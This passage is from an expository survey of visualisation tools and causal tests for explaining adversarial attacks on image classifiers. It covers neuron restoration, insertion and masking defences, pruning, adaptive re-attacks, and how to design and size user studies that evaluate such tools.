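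Restoring or inserting a single channel never changes the prediction, so the usual criterion would wrongly rule out all six channels as causes of the error. But restoring D removes 3.0 points of the target class's 3.3-point margin. Reporting the change in the margin would show this effect.

The tests also need to include clean images. Deleting D lowers the margin on clean images of the target class from +2.8 to −0.2, so the edit that seemed to repair the network makes it misclassify these images. Restoration does not have this side effect, but a defender cannot use it because they do not have the benign version of an attacked image.

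Zero can also be an unusual value for a neuron. Mean ablation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes for image parts in vision-language models, uses an average value instead of zero. D's average over clean images of the two classes is 3.5. Setting D to this value gives a margin of +1.55 on both the attacked images and the clean target images, so the network still classifies the clean target images correctly, but the attack also still succeeds.

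### Groups of neurons and random controls

Restoring A and D together lowers the margin to −2.1, which undoes the attack. Inserting both into the benign run raises the margin to +1.9, which causes the error. However, three of the other 14 possible pairs also undo the attack when restored: B and D, D and E, and A and B. The attack can therefore be undone without restoring D. Restoring a randomly chosen pair leaves an average margin of about +1.0, so A and D do much better than chance, but they are not the only explanation of the error.

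Random neurons can be too weak a control if most of them are silent or unaffected by the attack. A better control is a neuron whose activation changes by a similar amount. F is a good control for D, because the attack raises both activations by 6, and restoring F has no effect.

In the last layer, the effects of several channels add up. Earlier layers are harder to test because a rectifier can make the effect of one neuron depend on another. Suppose a later neuron receives P + Q − 10, and the attack raises both P and Q from 0 to 6. The neuron's activation is then 2. Restoring either P or Q to 0 brings the activation back to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. Inserting the attacked value of only one of them into the clean network gives −4, which the rectifier turns into 0, so neither seems to have any effect. Running both tests on the neurons separately and together reveals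 the interaction.

A large layer has too many groups of neurons to test them all. With 512 neurons, there are 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. A researcher can instead restore the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 neurons from a ranking and plot the margin for each group size, alongside a curve for random groups of the same sizes. Attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation that needs less computation, can help choose the candidates, but the researcher still needs to test the final groups by restoring their neurons.

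### Inserting attacked channels into a clean run

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the insertion test on a large scale and called it Adversarial Intervention. They attacked correctly classified images with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They then replaced some of the clean channels in the first convolutional layer with their attacked versions. They tried every possible group of channels in the two smaller networks and every group of up to four in the largest.

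Their main measure is

average effect on logits = average over images of √(Σ (class score after insertion − benign class score)²)

where "logits" are the class scores before softmax and the sum runs over all classes. A channel's own score is the average over all groups of a given size that include it. They also measured the fall in accuracy, which starts at 100% because they used only correctly classified images. The table gives results for the most damaging groups.

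| Images | Channels in the layer | Channels inserted | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | 7 | More than 70 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | Up to 19 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | Up to 98 points |
| Imagenette, ten ImageNet classes | 32 | 4 | More than 50 points |

The CIFAR-10 result is the most striking. Sixteen channels form 560 groups of three, and most of these groups had little effect, so they serve as a built-in control. The channels that did the most damage in groups also did the most when inserted alone.

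Coppola and Lee did not restore the three channels in an attacked run, so we don't know whether the attack needs them or could succeed through the other 13. They also did not insert channels from images with random noise of the same size. Real images never give the later layers a mixture of clean and disturbed channels, so the mismatch itself could cause some of the errors.

Like Zhang and colleagues' measure of importance, the effect on logits counts changes that do not favour one class over another. If channel F had a large and equal weight for both classes, it could rank above D without changing the margin.

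Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 test with two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. The ranking of channel groups was nearly the same as with Auto-PGD, which is good evidence that the channels' vulnerability comes from the network and not from one attack. However, accuracy collapsed only when they inserted almost all the channels. They conclude that these attacks affect the network differently, but a simpler explanation is that both search for the smallest alteration that causes an error, while Auto-PGD alters the image as much as its limit allows. If the complete attack barely succeeds, inserting only some of its channels will usually fail.

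Coppola and Lee also found that channels with a larger kernel norm, the square root of the summed squared weights in the filter, tend to be more vulnerable. They suggest that larger weights amplify the attacker's noise. The correlation is less secure than it looks, because the plot includes each channel once for every group size from 1 to 15, so its 240 points come from only 16 channels and are far from independent. ResNet-20, the network they used for CIFAR-10, also normally rescales every channel right after this layer, which would cancel the effect of a filter's overall size. They say the finding needs testing on more data sets and networks.

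There seems to be no published replication, but *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests a related idea by disturbing the weights instead of the images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a 5% disturbance to the top tenth of neurons by weight sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing any other tenth had little effect. On Mini-ImageNet, the lowest tenth was also fragile when the disturbance had the same absolute size for all neurons. So large weights are only a rough guide to which neurons are vulnerable, even to this simpler kind of damage.

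Early layers also seem to be important in vision transformers. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), researchers neutralised the neurons most sensitive to an attack, layer by layer. Neutralising them in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while doing so only in the last few layers left accuracy near zero. One likely reason is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so an early disturbance stays in the total even if later neurons no longer respond to it.

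### Deleting channels from attacked images

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, used deletion to compare the channels that the network relies on for clean and attacked images. For each image, Debbi deleted the channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. These scores show which channels support the prediction. Debbi then compared them with the scores for a "prototype", the image of that class that the network classifies most confidently.

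For 4,211 of 6,000 clean ImageNet images, the correct class was among the five whose prototypes had the most similar lists. After a targeted PGD attack, which succeeded on 5,558 images, the predicted class was among the five in only 855 cases. Attacked images therefore seem to reach the target class through different channels than typical images of that class do. This fits the idea behind Bluff's attack-only neurons, and the evidence comes from an intervention instead of activation alone.

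A stricter comparison, based on overlap between an image's top three channels and its prototype's top ten, gave 1,400 matches for clean images and 33 for the same PGD attack. The difference is large, but more than three-quarters of the clean images also failed to match, so using the rule to detect attacks would raise many false alarms.

Debbi also reports that images attacked with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, have no causal channels, because every deletion score is zero. As with vulnerability maps, the scores are more likely zero because the network is so confident in the wrong class that deleting one channel hardly lowers that class's probability. PGD gave nearly the same result when Debbi doubled its strength from 8 to 16, which would make the network more confident. Scores based on the margin would show whether the channels still matter.

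### Neuron editing in Massif and Bluff

Neither Massif nor Bluff lets the user run these tests. Das and colleagues reported that they were working on real-time neuron deletion for Massif. For Bluff, they planned to let the user delete a neuron and immediately see the effect on the pathway and the prediction.

The feature was probably never released. Das and colleagues' public code for Bluff has scripts for generating attacked images, ranking neurons and calculating influence, but its instructions don't cover editing a neuron. A May 2024 listing of the repository dates their last update to May 2023. One obstacle may be that Bluff displays results calculated in advance, while deleting a neuron in an early layer requires running the network again. Deleting one in the last layer would be much easier, because a browser could calculate the new margin with one multiplication and one subtraction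 if the tool stored each channel's pooled activation and class weights.

Das and colleagues also suggest that a future defence could block the "alternative routes" an attack uses. In the six-channel example, the obvious way is to delete the two attack-only channels, E and F. This works well against the weak attack, whose margin falls from +0.8 to −1.2. Clean images are still classified correctly, with margins of −3.9 for the source class and +2.4 for the target class. But the strong attack relies mainly on A and D, so its margin falls only from +3.3 to +2.5.

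### Attacking the edited network again

Even an edit that stops every existing adversarial image may offer little protection, because the attacker made those images for the original network. After the edit, an attacker can recalculate the gradient and look for another way to raise the margin. For example, deleting D leaves the strong attack with a margin of −0.2. If the other channels keep their strong-attack values, the attacker only needs to raise E from 2 to just above 2.5 to make the network wrong again. E reached 5 in the weak attack, and that value would bring the margin to +1.0.

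Real networks have many such alternatives. *NAT* (2025) trained image generators that each attack one chosen neuron, ranked the neurons by how well the attacks worked on a different network, and listed the top 40. Deleting the first neuron on such a list still leaves an attacker 39 others to try.

The new attack should also account for how the defence works. The adaptive attacks in *ATAC* (2025), for instance, have full access to the defence, including the threshold that determines when it corrects an image. If a defence uses random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, so the noise no longer hides the best direction.

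The attack's loss function also matters. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a training method that masks sensitive parts of the input image. Networks trained this way resisted attacks based on cross-entropy, the standard training loss, but could remain vulnerable to an attack based on differences between class scores. Although the method masks pixels rather than neurons, the same problem could easily arise after a neuron edit, so it is worth testing with attacks based on at least two losses.

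### A defence that masks neurons

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) tested their own neuron edits in this way. They first measured how PGD changed activations in the last layers of five adversarially trained networks. When the attack succeeded, the neurons important for the correct class lost 33% of their activation on average, and those important for the wrong class gained 33%. Neurons important for no class changed by less than 1%. This suggests that these layers contain few attack-only neurons, though increases and decreases may have cancelled out in the average.

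When the attack failed, the neurons for the correct class fell even more, by 48% on average, but those for the other classes fell by only about 4%. The losses in failed attacks ranged from 13% to 85% across the five networks. Still, a large fall in the correct class's neurons is not enough to cause an error, and a picture that shows only successful attacks would hide this.

The defence tries to stop activity from shifting to the wrong class's neurons. It works as follows.

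1. Before deployment, rank the neurons in one late layer for each class. One method deletes each neuron in turn and measures the average fall in the class's score on images of that class. The other uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether the neuron responds most to images that fit the class's name.
2. When a new image arrives, add a little random noise and run the network once to get a provisional class.
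3. Run the network again on the image without the noise, but keep only the top neurons for the provisional class and mask the rest. The result of this second run is the final answer.

Ranking 512 neurons takes about 28 minutes by deletion and two minutes with CLIP. The table gives the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network in which the defence keeps 50 of 640 neurons. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network resists all nine attacks. Three of these target the defended network directly, and the other six use images made to attack the undefended network.

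| Version | Clean images | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Random neurons, with noise | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Deletion ranking, without noise | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Deletion ranking, with noise | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |
| CLIP ranking, with noise | 84.98% | 60.26% | 57.46% |

The random control supports the ranking, because keeping 50 random neurons for each class gives no real gain. It also shows that this layer is highly redundant, since the network classifies clean images almost as well after losing more than 90% of its neurons at random. Deleting one neuron from such a layer will therefore rarely have a visible effect.

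Without the noise, the gain of 2.4 points under AutoAttack disappears in the worst case, because an attacker only has to fool the undefended network. The first run then produces the wrong provisional class, and the mask keeps the neurons that support that class. The noise sometimes corrects the provisional class, which leaves a gain of 1.76 points. On ImageNet, the gain for the stronger of two networks is 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test images, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

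These gains are small but more credible than most. Under the same nine attacks, three earlier test-time defences improved on the undefended network by half a point at most and sometimes did slightly worse. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) independently tested test-time defences, including this one, and reports that they make its transferred attack succeed less often but can also reduce accuracy on clean images. Kulkarni and Weng found almost no such loss of accuracy, but that may not hold for every network.

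### Pruning and retraining

Masking leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas pruning permanently removes weights or neurons, and engineers usually train the remaining network further. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2019) describes a method that prunes during adversarial training. It measures how much an attack distorts each internal feature, prunes the most vulnerable features, and penalises vulnerability in the rest. The paper reports higher accuracy on both attacked and clean images with a fraction of the original parameters. Because the network trains against attacks throughout, it can adapt when an attack moves to other features, unlike a network pruned once after training.

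Later assessments of pruning are less favourable. *Two is Better than One* (2025), which proposes a competing method, concludes that earlier adversarial pruning methods lost robustness when they removed a large share of the weights and struggled against adaptive attacks. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers pruned an adversarially trained ResNet18 and then trained it further on CIFAR-10. Its robustness fell much faster than its accuracy on clean images, even when the further training included attacks. An engineer who checked only accuracy on clean images could therefore miss the damage.

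*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports the opposite result. A network without 80% of its weights was more accurate than the full network under the fast gradient method and PGD, at nearly every attack strength and on two data sets. The paper's unconfirmed explanation is that the pruning removed weights that respond strongly to changes in image style, and that attacks exploit the same weights. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. *Domain-Aware Pruning* removes individual weights, selected for their effect on unfamiliar kinds of images, while the ResNet18 study removes larger units from a network that was already robust.

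Neither result shows whether pruning the neurons that a visualisation highlights works better than pruning others. To test that, a researcher could make three copies of one network and prune the highlighted neurons from the first, the same number of random neurons from the second, and the same number of neurons with similar activations but low vulnerability scores from the third. After retraining all three in the same way, the researcher would need to generate new adversarial images for each copy, because images made for the original network would make the copy that had changed most look the most robust.

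## Evaluating the tool with people

Users can come away with the wrong explanation of an error even when a visualisation highlights the neurons that cause it. They may follow a thick line to a neuron that has no effect, or trust a label that does not apply to the attacked image. Only a user study can test what people conclude from the visualisation, because restoring neurons only tests whether the highlighted ones cause the error.

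The evaluations of three other tools are worth comparing with those of the four main systems. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) describes AdvEx, which teaches beginners about attacks. AdvEx shows how a network's accuracy and class probabilities change as the user raises the attack strength, but it does not show neurons. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, which lets users alter a three-dimensional scene, such as a dog on grass, and immediately see how two networks and some of their neurons respond. *AdvAttackVis* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets users train an attack on handwritten digits and inspect its results.

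| Tool | Participants | Task | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massif | None, only an invented user | Scenario written by the designers | None | None |
| Bluff | Researchers, students and collaborators, number not stated | Try the tool | None | Informal feedback |
| AEVis, 2020 | One expert | Explain two misclassified images | None | Account of his reasoning |
| Li and colleagues | Two outside experts | Follow the designers' cases and comment | None | Interview comments |
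| AdvEx, learners | 12 beginners | Explore one attack freely | The same people beforehand | Quiz and questionnaire |
| AdvEx, experts | Seven experts | Explore two attacks on four networks | None | Comments |
| Perturber | Five researchers, three of them co-authors | Explore freely | None | Observations, two of them tested later |
| AdvAttackVis | None | Case study by the designers | None | Attack success and network confidence |

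None of these evaluations compares the tool with a simpler display, such as a ranked list of neurons, so they cannot show whether drawing the neurons helps people more than listing them.

### Scenarios and designers' own cases

The Massif paper describes an invented analyst called Hailey, who wants to know why an attack makes a network classify pandas as armadillos. She finds three interesting neurons, decides which to examine first, and traces one of them back to the previous layer. The designers wrote her reactions, so she never misreads a colour or follows a false lead. A scenario like this explains how a tool is meant to work, and writing one can reveal a missing function, but it doesn't show what real users would do.

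Bluff's scenarios have the same limits. Das and colleagues also report positive feedback from people who tried Bluff, but they don't include the comments. They planned user studies of its usability and functions. Li and colleagues cited only the original paper when they discussed Bluff in 2023, which is weak evidence that no user study had appeared by then.

In the AdvAttackVis case study, Ding and colleagues attacked 2,075 digits, and the network misclassified all but seven. For those seven, its confidence in the correct digit fell from 100% to 73% at most. They then chose one successful attack from each class and explained it with maps of the pixels that most influenced the network. They conclude that the case demonstrates the system's usability and effectiveness, but the attack success rate and confidence scores measure the network. Testing usability would require users, preferably people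 who did not build the system.

### What experts can judge

The AEVis expert was a real user, but he knew the project well. He belonged to the contest-winning team, had helped set the requirements for AEVis, and had evaluated the 2018 version. Cao and colleagues write that he chose the panda and the cannon by their scores, but they also say these were the same two image pairs used in the earlier study. His explanation in 2020 may therefore have been deeper partly because he had seen the images before. Giving him new images, half with the old version of the tool and half with the new, would have separated the effect of the new design from the effect of his experience.

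Li and colleagues recruited two research scientists who were not co-authors, which makes their praise more independent. But in sessions of about 90 minutes, the team guided these experts through cases it had already worked out, pausing at findings that prompted comments. The experts could judge whether an explanation sounded reasonable, but the sessions did not test whether they would have found it themselves or noticed if it was wrong.

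Such interviews are good for learning how experts work. One of the two experts said that his colleagues usually produce visual evidence with separate pieces of Python code, which slows their analysis, and that linked views would make the analysis easier. The other wanted to retrain the network with the wheels masked so that it would learn other features of cars.

The experts' agreement with a finding is much weaker evidence, because a misleading picture can lead even an experienced person to a suggestion that seems reasonable. The first expert also agreed that the cluster tree helps to find "dead" neurons, which engineers could remove to make the network smaller. But the "dead" neurons in the plane example probably include neuron 214, the car-wheel neuron, and removing it could damage the network's ability to recognise cars.

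The seven experts who tried AdvEx worked more freely, spending up to 30 minutes on each of two attacks with an optional task list and commenting as they went. They sometimes found it hard to distinguish images that the network already misclassified from those that the attack had changed. Two also wanted to compare one network at two attack strengths side by side.

Two of the seven experts had already taken part in the interviews that shaped AdvEx's design. You et al. also sorted the experts' comments under the tool's five design goals, plus a theme for usability. This makes it easy to find support for each goal, but an unexpected problem may not fit under any heading. Some experts predicted that beginners would find AdvEx easy to use, but confirming this requires testing it with beginners.

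The number of people needed to find faults is fairly small. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants meets it is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one user in three has an 87% chance of appearing with five participants, but only a 56% chance with two. A fault that affects one in ten has a 41% chance with five. A few sessions can therefore improve a design considerably, although they give little evidence of how accurately people use it.

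### Thinking aloud and testing the ideas

In a think-aloud session, participants describe what they are trying to do while they use the tool. The researcher can see where they hesitate, what they overlook and how they reach a conclusion. The Perturber study used this method in sessions of about an hour, although one of the five participants worked alone and sent a written report.

Sietzen and colleagues asked participants to state their intention before each action and to mention any response they expected from the network. This meant that participants' predictions could be tested, which is harder to do in an interview about finished cases. One participant expected blurring the image to disturb a network trained on artistically restyled photographs more than a standard one, but it did not for the scene he tried.

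Three participants noticed that an adversarially trained network seemed surprisingly sensitive to changes such as zooming and rotation, and two noticed that it was sensitive to the background. Sietzen and colleagues then tested these observations on ResNet-50, a different network from the one in the tool. On photographs with misleading backgrounds, the standard version was 22.3% accurate and the adversarially trained version 12.3%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Part of this gap may arise because adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images too.

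To test rotation, they rendered four objects from 28 viewpoints each and measured how much the class scores changed as the object turned. The scores changed more in the adversarially trained network for three of the four objects. Class scores can change without changing the predicted class, so comparing accuracy would have been a more direct test. Still, checking users' ideas on another network gives much better evidence than asking them whether they gained insight.

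In *Visual Analytics for Convolutional Neural Network Robustness*, Sietzen writes that participants produced several hypotheses, of which the researchers investigated and confirmed two. The study does not give a success rate. Two confirmed out of three would be impressive, but two out of several dozen would be little evidence that the tool is useful. To calculate the rate, a researcher would have to record every hypothesis and test all of them or a random sample.

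The participants also based most of their insights on changes in the network's predictions, which they could have seen without any neurons on the screen. One found the synthetic images of neurons hard to interpret and recommended adding real photographs. Sietzen and colleagues still consider the neurons important for understanding which image features affect the decision. Giving half the participants a version without the neurons would test this.

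### Quizzes and questionnaires

AdvEx (You et al.) has the most systematic evaluation of the seven tools. Its 12 participants knew some machine learning but little or nothing about attacks.

1. Participants took a quiz with four questions on basic machine learning and five on attacks.
2. They had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 images. On average they used about 16 minutes.
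3. They rated the tool in a questionnaire.
4. They took a second quiz with the same nine questions and ten new ones about attacks.

You and colleagues excluded two participants who scored below 50% on the basic questions. The other ten raised their average score on the attack questions from 50% to 93%. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 58 percentage points for the gain, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their scores on the basic questions hardly changed (85% before and 82.5% after), which suggests they did not simply get better at taking quizzes.

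The cause of the gain is less clear. AdvEx contains written explanations and interactive graphics, and participants could have learned most of the answers by reading. The first quiz also showed them what to look for, and they knew that a second would follow and that the three best performers would receive an extra $10. You and colleagues left out a comparison group because other tools were too limited or had a different purpose, and because ordinary teaching materials are passive. But comparing participants with a group that read the same text for the same length of time would test whether the graphics add anything to it.

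Even a well-controlled version of this quiz would not show whether people can diagnose an attack, because someone can know how an attacker uses the gradient and still choose the wrong neuron when examining a misclassified picture of a panda.

In the questionnaire, participants rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7. Typical ratings were 6 for learning, engagement and enjoyment, and between 1 and 2 for stress. Standard questionnaires make such ratings easier to compare across tools. The System Usability Scale combines ten statements into a score from 0 to 100, and the NASA Task Load Index measures workload on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Both can show that a tool is awkward or tiring. However, workload may also be low because a persuasive picture leads people to stop checking too early.

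### A satisfied user can have the wrong answer

The AdvEx results give a small example of how people's sense of having learned can differ from their performance. All 12 participants gave a rating of at least 5 out of 7 to the statement that they had learned about attacks. Based on the published averages, the two excluded participants' score on the attack questions rose only from 60% to 73%. The AdvEx paper interprets the results for all 12 as evidence that the tool also works for people without basic knowledge of machine learning. A gain of 13 percentage points by two people is weak evidence for this, although their ratings were as favourable as those of the others.

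With a neuron visualisation, the risk is greater because users rarely learn whether their diagnosis was correct. Suppose a tool highlights neurons D and F from the six-channel example after the strong attack. Only D contributed to the error, but one user blames D and another blames F. Since both activations rose by 6, and each user can come up with a plausible explanation involving the target class from their neuron's example images, both may be satisfied with their diagnosis.

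Interviews can encourage this satisfaction. In the Perturber sessions, two of the designers watched and helped, and many participants in such studies are colleagues of the people who built the tool, so they have little reason to be harsh. Having an independent researcher run the sessions reduces politeness, but the main problem remains that neither the participant nor the researcher knows the correct diagnosis.

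### The study planned for Massif

Das and colleagues planned a laboratory study of Massif in which students with basic knowledge of deep learning would have edited a network to protect it from targeted attacks, for several pairs of source and target classes. Their score would have been the fall in the attack's success rate. The researchers would also have surveyed the students before and after, asking whether they had gained insight into the network's failures and what they considered when editing it.

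This is a better measure than approval, but students could score well by damaging the network, as deleting D does in the six-channel example. Under the planned score, such an edit would earn full credit. The table gives an invented example with two students.

| | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 90% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
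| Second student | 90% | 70% | 70% | 69% |

The first student would win 50 points to 20, although the second student's network is far more useful. The score therefore needs to include accuracy on clean images, especially those of the target class. The researcher also has to attack each edited network again, as with any neuron edit.

The description of the study does not mention a group that worked without Massif. At a minimum, the study would need some students to work from a plain list of neurons. Another useful comparison would be a short program that deletes the first few neurons on that list. If the program protects the network as well as students using Massif do, they do not need the visualisation to choose the neurons, though it may still help them understand the attack.

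### A network with a known weakness

To score a diagnosis, the researcher needs to know the correct answer. One solution is to build a weakness into a network, much as Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit to InceptionV1 to make its synthetic images misleading.

1. Start with an adversarially trained network and an attack strength at which it classifies most of the test images correctly.
2. Add a channel in a middle layer that responds to a faint pattern, such as a fine diagonal grid, and connect it so that it raises the score of the target class.
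3. Add several decoy channels that respond to the same pattern just as strongly, but raise the scores of the source and target classes equally.
4. Attack the altered network with PGD, which is likely to exploit the new channel because the other routes are better protected.
5. Keep an image only if restoring the vulnerable channel corrects the error, and restoring every other channel in that layer does not.
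6. Build more networks with the weakness in different places, so that participants cannot learn one answer and repeat it.

Each question then shows an attacked image and asks which of six marked neurons to restore to correct the error. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The other five neurons are decoys whose activations change as much as the vulnerable neuron's, which makes the question realistic.

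A planted weakness is simpler than most real ones, which may involve many neurons at once, so some questions should use ordinary attacks on an ordinary network. For these, the researcher restores each of the six neurons beforehand and uses the question only if restoring one of them lowers the margin clearly more than restoring the others. Good results on the planted weaknesses but poor ones on ordinary attacks would mean that the tool helps only with unusually simple cases.

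### The list and the misleading display

The researcher assigns participants at random to one of three groups. The first uses the full tool. The second uses a plain list of the same neurons, sorted by the best available vulnerability score. The third uses a misleading display that looks the same as the tool, but in which the researcher has shuffled the scores and connections among the neurons in each layer so that a decoy appears most important.

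The ranked list is a hard baseline to beat. If its score is accurate, the right neuron will often be at the top, and people can answer correctly in seconds. A tool that does no better on this task is worth using only if it helps people with another, such as finding the earlier neuron where the error began.

The list also contains less information than the tool, so people could do better with the tool because of the extra information rather than the drawing. If they do better with the tool, it would be worth adding a fourth group that gets all the tool's information in a table, to test whether the drawing itself helps.

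The misleading display tests whether people rely on the picture. The accuracy figures below are invented to show how a researcher might interpret different results.

| Tool | Ranked list | Misleading display | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 10% | The picture helps, and people follow it |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | The picture is clear, but a list works as well |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | People answer from something other than the display |

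The last result could happen if the example images give away the answer, or if participants guess from what they know about the classes. This is a real risk because people in the experiments on neuron labels did better than chance without any information about the neuron.

The researcher needs to tell participants before they agree to take part that some displays may contain errors, and should tell them afterwards which ones did. The person running the session should not know which display is correct, to avoid giving hints. The researcher should also set the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data, because in a study as small as AdvEx's, leaving out two people removes a sixth of the sample.

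### Accuracy, time and confidence

Accuracy is the main measure, but time matters because an expert may have hundreds of errors to examine. If people answer 80% of questions correctly with the tool, taking four minutes each, and 75% with the list, taking one minute each, many users would sensibly choose the list. The researcher should report the time for all answers, not only correct ones, because people often give up quickly on hard questions and the times for correct answers alone would hide this.

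After each answer, participants state how likely they think it is to be correct, from 0% to 100%. The Brier score combines this confidence with the result:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score is the mean squared difference between a participant's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose a participant answers six out of ten questions correctly and states a confidence of 90% every time. The score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33. Someone with the same answers and a confidence of 60% gets (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. The two are equally accurate, but the first would be more likely to act on a wrong diagnosis.

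Comparing people's confidence with the correct and misleading displays is especially useful because it shows whether confidence depends on the content being correct. If people are 85% confident with both, but right 80% of the time with the correct display and 10% with the misleading one, their confidence comes from how the tool looks. Interviews would not reveal this difference in accuracy, because both groups would report gaining insight.

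### How many people are needed

The number of participants depends on the difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose 60% of people answer correctly with the list and 80% with the tool, and each person answers one question. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.8, and p is their average, 0.7. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is

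n = (1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.632)² / 0.2² = 3.25 / 0.04 ≈ 81.1

so each group needs 82 people. Three groups need 246. If the researcher compares the tool with both other displays and tests each comparison at 2.5% to allow for having two chances of a false result, the number rises to 99 per group, or 297 in total.

Detecting smaller differences requires much larger groups. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes 356 people per group, more than four times as many. In a study with six people per group, even a large difference can be inconclusive. If all six people with the tool answer correctly and only two of the six with the list do, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.06.

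### Several questions for each person

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion. Someone who is good at the first question will probably be good at the next, so ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. If m is the number of questions and r is the correlation between answers from the same person, the number of people per group becomes

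people = 82 × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

| Questions per person | People per group if r = 0.05 | People per group if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 |

With a correlation of 0.2, going from 10 questions to 20 reduces each group by only three people, and the participants will be more tired. A pilot study can provide a rough estimate of the correlation. For groups as small as eight, the formula underestimates how many people are needed, so it is safer to recruit a few more.

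A common mistake is to count every answer as a separate participant. Eight people who answer ten questions each give 80 answers, which looks like enough for one group. But if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, those 80 are equivalent to only about 29 independent answers.

A study often needs fewer participants if each person uses both the tool and the list, on different questions. If everyone answers one question with each, about 84 people are enough, compared with a total of 164 in two separate groups. The number falls further if people who do well with one display also tend to do well with the other. Half the participants should start with the tool and half with the list, because experience with one may help with the other. Each question should also appear equally often with each display, so that neither gets the easier images.

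Questions vary in difficulty and participants vary in skill. A study with 200 participants but only two images could produce a precise result that holds only for those two images. The result is more likely to hold for new attacks if the study uses 20 or 30 images from several pairs of classes, and a statistical model that allows for differences between both people and images.

### When there are only a few experts

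Few people have years of experience with adversarial attacks, so a researcher may be able to recruit only five experts. Students are a reasonable choice for the large experiment if it tests whether people can read the display, but they may not use the tool as experts do, so experts are still needed for realistic diagnoses.

A study with only five experts can gather more evidence by having each examine many cases. With 33 cases each, they make 165 diagnoses, about half with the tool and half with the list, which is close to the two groups of 82 in the earlier calculation. Because every expert uses both displays, differences in skill between experts largely cancel out. At three minutes per case, each expert needs about an hour and 40 minutes, which could be split into two sessions. The conclusion would apply to these five experts, and the tool might not help others by the same amount.

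Studies should report each expert's results separately, since an average can hide that one person benefited greatly and the others not at all. A single expert's results can also be informative. For example, if an expert chooses correctly between two neurons in 15 of 20 cases, someone guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

Experts' open-ended explanations are also worth collecting if they lead to predictions. Before seeing any test result, the expert writes down which neuron to restore, how far the margin should fall, and what result would show that the explanation is wrong. The researcher then runs the test and reports every prediction, including those that failed. For example, when the network mistook a cannon for a racket, the AEVis expert could have predicted that restoring the wheel-shaft channel would bring back the response of the wheel channel, and tested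 this with one more run of the network.
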